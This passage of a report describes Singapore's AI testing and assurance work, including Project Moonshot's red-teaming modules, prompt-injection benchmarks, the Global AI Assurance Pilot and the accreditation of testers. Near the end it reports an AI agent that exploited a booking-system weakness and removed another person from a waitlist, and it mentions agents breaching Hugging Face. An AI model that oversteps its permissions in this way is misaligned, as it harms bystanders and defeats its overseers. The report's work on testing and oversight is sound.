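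Benchmarking means giving the system a fixed set of tasks and scoring its answers, for example on how well it understands a local language or culture. Because every system gets the same tasks, a company can compare several models before choosing one. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke harmful output. Moonshot's attack modules are designed to manipulate an application into producing inappropriate or violent content. Singapore's Government Technology Agency contributed a tool that detects vulgar terms in Singlish, the local form of English. A test written abroad would probably miss these terms. Moonshot also includes recommended baselines as a common starting point for companies deciding what to test.

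Tay said that benchmarking and red-teaming complement each other. A benchmark is easier to repeat than red-teaming, but a developer who knows the questions in advance can train a model to do well on them. Red-teaming can uncover failures that the benchmark's designers did not think of. An application that does well on either could still fail on a question or attack that nobody tried.

Teo said that members of the Foundation, including DataRobot, Resaro and Singtel, had helped validate Moonshot. The Foundation later revised AI Verify's checklist to cover generative AI too. One new item in its testing framework is whether a company labels AI-generated content. Under the revision, a company should also disclose red-teaming results where applicable.

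### Benchmarks and standards on the 2024 panel

Right after the demonstration, a panel discussed evaluation tools and standards. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the speakers compared AI safety to a "tech stack" in which policymakers, standards bodies, regulators and third-party testers each supply a layer. Wael William Diab, who chairs the international committee on AI standards, said the committee worked efficiently because it could build on standards from related fields such as information security.

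Peter Mattson, president of MLCommons, said that AI safety was hard to define because an AI system is like a black box. Benchmarks offered a way to measure it, and the results could feed into technical standards. A standard like ISO 42001 covers an organisation's procedures rather than the safety of a particular AI system, so a company with excellent procedures can still release a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

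### What came of the MLCommons partnership

Two days before the panel, Mattson and Ong Chen Hui had signed a memorandum of intent to develop common safety benchmarks, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Collaboration with MLCommons*. Ong signed as chair of the Foundation's governing committee. Moonshot users could already try an early version of the benchmarks, v0.5.

MLCommons released the first full version, AILuminate, in December 2024. It used over 24,000 test prompts in twelve hazard categories, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). None of the tested models had access to the prompts in advance or to the model that evaluated their answers. AILuminate used one set of metrics and an outside tester, so it came much closer than AI Verify to what Sellitto and Zeller had asked for in 2023.

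AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) explains that the grades are relative to a reference set of models. On the scale that MLCommons published for a Chinese-language trial version, "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as the reference system. A model could earn that grade and still fail often if the reference system did too. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed target, which is fewer than 0.1% violating responses. The trial also assumed a user with at most moderate knowledge, so a good grade is weak evidence of how a model would withstand an expert attacker.

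MLCommons and the Foundation released a French version in February 2025, and by that May they had produced trial scores for Chinese-language models with the National University of Singapore (MLCommons, 2025). In late 2025, English and French were available, but Chinese was still in development. The memorandum led to a working benchmark within seven months, but the language work most obviously useful in Singapore took longer.

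### Speakers with ties to the Foundation

Several ATxAI speakers worked for organisations that ran or guided the Foundation. The titles below come from the conference programmes and IMDA's speaker notes.

| Speaker | Editions | Role at the time | Tie to the Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Tay | 2024 | Assistant director, IMDA | Led development of the AI Verify toolkit and worked with the Foundation |
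| Ong Chen Hui | 2022, 2023, 2024 | Assistant chief executive, IMDA | Chair of its governing committee by May 2024 |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | 2021, 2022, 2023 | Research executive, Google | Premier member from 2023 |
| Kathy Baxter | 2022, 2023 | Principal architect for ethical AI, Salesforce | Premier member from 2023 |
| Anup Kumar | 2023 | Regional technology chief for data and AI, IBM | Premier member from 2023 |
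| Natasha Crampton | 2024 | Chief responsible AI officer, Microsoft | Premier member from 2023 |
| Shameek Kundu | 2021, 2024 | Chief strategy officer, Truera | Executive director by May 2025 |

Google, Salesforce, IBM and Microsoft were members of the Foundation, but the programmes list no Foundation post for any of their speakers. Temasek had a looser tie to the Foundation through Aicadium. Temasek sent Zeller in 2023 and, in 2024, Sng Ren Yeong, who sat on the evaluation panel.

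Kundu spoke at two editions of ATxAI, both times for Truera, a company that sold software for testing AI. Before that, he had been chief data officer at Standard Chartered. Asia Tech x Singapore's *Shameek Kundu* lists him as the Foundation's executive director at the May 2025 summit, but he made his 2021 remarks on explainability while at Truera, years before he joined the Foundation.

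## Testing and assurance sessions at ATxSummit in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 IMDA included AI testing in ATxSummit's main programme. On the opening day, 28 May, Josephine Teo announced that Singapore had mapped its AI Verify testing framework, newly revised for generative AI, to a comparable framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). She said in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025* (Teo, 2025) that the mapping would make it easier for businesses to meet their AI safety obligations in both countries. The AI Verify Foundation identifies the NIST framework as the Generative AI Profile and notes an earlier mapping from 2023.

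A mapping shows which items in two frameworks match, so a company can reuse its paperwork. The mapping does not require an American customer to accept a test done in Singapore.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The next day Tan Kiat How presented the results of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the Foundation had launched in February. The pilot paired deployers of generative AI applications with specialist firms, which tested the applications between March and May.

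AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists the requirements. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and to use at least one large language model or a model that also handles images or sound. The test had to be technical, not a review of the company's procedures, and had to cover the whole application as well as its underlying model. The tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed the application, a restriction that AI Verify did not have.

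Official accounts give different figures for the pilot's size. It had 17 deployers and 16 testers, so "17 organisations" counts only the deployers, while the "more than 30 companies" in Tan's speech counts both groups. He also mentioned eight jurisdictions, but the executive summary of *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives Singapore and eight others, so he probably left out Singapore. Twelve of the applications were for internal users and five for external ones.

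The organisers wanted to test applications because most existing work dealt with the safety of the underlying models. A hospital can tolerate far fewer false statements than an internal helpdesk, even if both use the same model. An application also connects the model to a company's data and processes, and each connection can fail.

### What the testers learned

The first of the pilot's four lessons was that the risks worth testing depend on how an application is used. Most deployers chose to test for accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules of their field, and content safety. IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) recommends involving subject experts throughout, because narrowing the list of risks was difficult.

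The second was that nobody had the right test data ready. Participants rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check content safety in applications for outside users. Most wrote test cases for each application, and many also red-teamed it or simulated unusual situations.

The third was to check the steps inside the application. A system may retrieve a document, extract facts from it and then write an answer, and a tester who sees only the answer cannot tell which step went wrong. The Foundation considers such checks necessary for AI agents.

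The last lesson was about using language models as judges, where one model grades another's answers. This and human review were the most popular ways to evaluate results. A model can grade far more answers than a person, but it makes mistakes, so experts have to check its grades against their own. Shameek Kundu, who then ran the Foundation, told The Straits Times that the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust".

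These lessons come from practitioners' experience with 17 applications. They are good evidence of what testers find difficult, but weaker evidence of which methods catch the most faults, because the pilot was not a controlled comparison.

Practitioners discussed the lessons at a roundtable during the summit, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* (2025). Temasek and the testing firm Resaro had scheduled an AI assurance forum for about 30 experts on 26 May, three days before the roundtable. Asia Tech x Singapore listed the forum as a side event.

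### Changi General Hospital's report summaries

BioSpectrum Asia's *Singapore Unveils Insights from world's first technical testing of real world applications* called a demonstration with Changi General Hospital the highlight of the event. The public hospital had built an application that summarises reports on colonoscopies and the tissue removed during them. It extracts eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up under US guidelines. The hospital wanted to use the application widely without a person verifying every summary, so it needed an automatic check whose results matched its experts' judgments.

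The consulting firm SoftServe designed one, as described in AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025). It used about 100 anonymised past reports for which experts had recorded the correct answers. The hospital changed its prompt slightly so that the application also listed the eight facts in a fixed format that a program could read. SoftServe then planned five tests:

- Test A compared the extracted facts with the experts' facts.
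- Test B compared the application's recommendation with the experts'.
- Test C looked for contradictions among the extracted facts, such as a size for the largest adenoma (a type of polyp) in a report that found none.
- Test D checked the recommendation against the guidelines, which SoftServe had written as rules in Python.
- Test E would have checked the experts' own answers for consistency, but the team did not run it during the pilot.

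The work took the two teams about 30 hours. They kept the accuracy scores confidential but published some of what they learned. The application sometimes extracted a fact wrongly but still gave the right recommendation, because several criteria can lead to the same advice. For example, if either a large polyp or a high number of polyps is enough to bring the next examination forward, an application that miscounts the polyps may still give the right date for a patient with a large one. The same mistake could give the wrong date for another patient. Only Test A would reveal the problem, so this case supports looking inside the application.

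SoftServe used Python rules instead of a language model as judge, but the rules missed a few unusual cases. The team thought 100 reports were too few to capture the variety of real ones and mentioned 1,000 as a possible number for estimating real-world accuracy. Because Test E was skipped, an error in the experts' answers could make a correct summary look wrong.

The report concludes that an expert must be involved both when the hospital sets up the check and afterwards. One suggestion was to have the application estimate its confidence in each fact and send doubtful cases to a person. That would reduce manual work, but the hospital would first have to find out whether the application is usually less confident when it is wrong.

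### The Starter Kit

Tan also released a draft Starter Kit of voluntary guidelines on when, what and how to test. It covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, disclosure of sensitive data, and adversarial prompts (inputs written to defeat an application's safeguards). He said seven baseline tests were already available in Project Moonshot.

He did not list the seven in his speech. They are probably the tests in AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, which add up to seven if AILuminate's 12 categories of undesirable content count as one test.

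| Risk | Test | Prompts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | MMLU | 17,487 | Knowledge of 57 subjects, such as law and mathematics |
| Hallucination | Facts About Singapore | 276 | Knowledge of local topics, such as public housing |
| Undesirable content | AILuminate, 12 categories | 900 | Responses to prompts about crime, hate, self-harm and other hazards |
| Undesirable content | Singapore Safety Questions | 59 | Responses on culturally or legally sensitive local matters |
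| Undesirable content | Real Toxicity Prompts | 198,884 | Toxicity |
| Data disclosure | AILuminate Privacy | 100 | Whether the system gives out private information or helps someone obtain it |
| Adversarial prompts | CyberSecEval Prompt Injections | 251 | Resistance to instructions that try to override the system's own |

These are mostly the off-the-shelf benchmarks that the pilot's participants rarely used. MMLU tests general knowledge, so a high score would not show that Changi's application can count polyps. The tests are more useful as a first check on a public chatbot. Four of the seven use a language model as the judge, so a company should have a person read a sample of the answers before relying on the scores.

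IMDA published the finished version, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, in January 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented on the draft. It was closer to the pilot's lessons and added bias in decision-making as a fifth risk. Testers can test for this bias by changing a single attribute, such as an applicant's gender, and seeing whether the decision changes. The kit recommends testing the application's output first and then its components, especially if the output is disappointing.

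The "core benchmarks" that IMDA suggests in this version include AILuminate's safety benchmark for Western contexts, but not MMLU. IMDA was still developing five benchmarks of its own on facts, law and undesirable content in Singapore and Southeast Asia.

As with AI Verify, the company sets its own standard. Before testing, it sets a threshold for each relevant risk, and it reaches what the kit calls "baseline safety and reliability" if the results meet those thresholds. A customer would therefore have to ask for the thresholds as well as the result.

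### The 2026 talk, panel and AI Assurance Exchange

Lee Wan Sie, by then the Foundation's executive director, gave the summit's talk on assurance on 21 May 2026. She also headed AI governance and safety at IMDA. According to ATxSG's *Assuring the Future*, the programme also included two executives from testing firms: April Chin, co-chief executive of Resaro, and Fion Lee-Madan, chief product officer of Asenion. Lee argued that trust in AI requires rigorous testing and independent validation, and the two executives supported accrediting testers.

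The summit also had a 55-minute panel on governance much like those at ATxAI. ATxSG's *Building AI's Guardrails* lists Denise Wong of IMDA as moderator and five speakers: Karan Bhatia of Google, Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, and Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who had spoken at ATxAI in 2023 while at NIST. Their topics included the difficulties of putting governance into practice and whether current approaches could keep up with the technology.

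The more technical discussion took place at the AI Assurance Exchange, where more than 80 practitioners attended a session on 13 new case studies, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2026). The applications included a legal research tool, an accounting app that uses AI agents, a voicebot for training medical students and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. Changi General Hospital took part again with a different application, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about clinical guidelines.

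### The Global AI Assurance Sandbox

The 13 cases came from the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which continued the pilot's pairing of deployers and testers and extended it to AI agents. By May 2026 the Foundation had counted 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies. Md Nur's *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them* dates that count from February 2025, when the pilot began, so the 30 almost certainly consist of the pilot's 17 applications and the 13 new cases.

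In one case, Dynamo AI tested a multilingual customer service chatbot for Fourtitude.asia that looks up information in a set of documents before it answers. The AI Verify Foundation reports that the testers covered the Starter Kit's four original risks and added religious, royal, political and racial sensitivities. They concluded that a company cannot copy guardrails, the filters on a chatbot's inputs and outputs, from one setting to another. A filter built for American customers might block abuse but let through a joke about a king that would cause serious offence elsewhere.

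Language posed a similar problem for the Thai firm KBTG. Vulcan tested the firm's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in the Roman alphabet. Lee had said at a Foundation event in early 2026 that applications in Southeast Asia need testing that accounts for the region's languages and cultures, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2026).

### Accrediting the testers

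On 18 May 2026, two days before the summit opened, Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) at a separate event, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The programme is meant to help deployers choose competent outside firms to test their systems. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), Teo said that deployers naturally ask whom they can trust as a tester. According to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the Foundation said there was no clear definition of a qualified firm.

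After the pilot, Miguel Fernandes of the testing firm Resaro had also suggested in AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* that formal accreditation could help ensure a common standard.

Under the programme, a firm declares which testing services it offers, and the Foundation checks its technical competence against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. The Foundation also looks at the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. It charges no fees, and firms must renew their accreditation after 12 months, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*.

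On 14 October IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. He cautioned that accreditation covers specific competencies and does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Asenion had expressed interest in May but was not in the first group, which is weak evidence about its competence because firms can still apply.

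Resaro and Asenion stood to gain from the scheme they praised on stage in May, because the Foundation offers accredited firms more credibility and introductions to customers. Chin also overstated what accreditation does, saying it brings independent evidence of how an AI product was built and how it will perform. The Foundation accredits the tester, not the product, and warns that a test leaves some risks uncovered and does not apply to later changes.

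Lee-Madan said accreditation would let firms prove their independence as well as their competence. The Foundation's published criteria do not mention independence from clients. A deployer usually chooses and pays its tester, so even a competent firm has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. The Foundation could address this by requiring firms to disclose their other business with a client, or by limiting who may choose the tester.

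The market is also small. Four of the five accredited firms had tested nine of the Sandbox's 13 new cases, so the Foundation was assessing companies it already worked with. It knew their work well, but rejecting them would have reflected badly on its Sandbox.

Accreditation alone cannot make test results comparable. Participants in the pilot wanted two testers to reach the same outcome on the same system, which requires agreed methods. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

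A single test also goes out of date when the application changes. In a report presented at the 2026 summit, Resaro and Partnership on AI proposed a five-level quality scale and ongoing assessment instead of one-time certification, according to Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*. Resaro would earn more from repeated tests, but the argument is sound for any application that its owner keeps updating.

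### AI agents and the limits of testing applications

AI agents make testing harder because they take actions as well as answer questions. In January 2026, Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, voluntary guidance intended to keep people accountable for what agents do. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, Teo (2026) announced an update to the framework with case studies from companies such as PwC and Workday. The government also released a case study on the responsible use of OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

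A Starter Kit for testing agents followed on 14 October. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit covers the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses, the decisions it makes and whether it stays within its permissions. Ng mentioned an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class but found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. The log of the agent's actions would show the problem, but a tester who checked only whether it had booked the class could have recorded a success.

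Testing the application could plausibly have caught that fault before release. It would have done little to stop the OpenAI agents from breaching Hugging Face, because the developer had not yet released them and no deployer had an application to test.

Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University, the keynote speaker at the Foundation's event in early 2026, called for continually updated evaluation of models and a framework for fitting AI into an organisation's work. The pilot tested applications, but its organisers also described work on model safety as necessary. They did not consider that work sufficient, but their programmes depend on developers doing it well.
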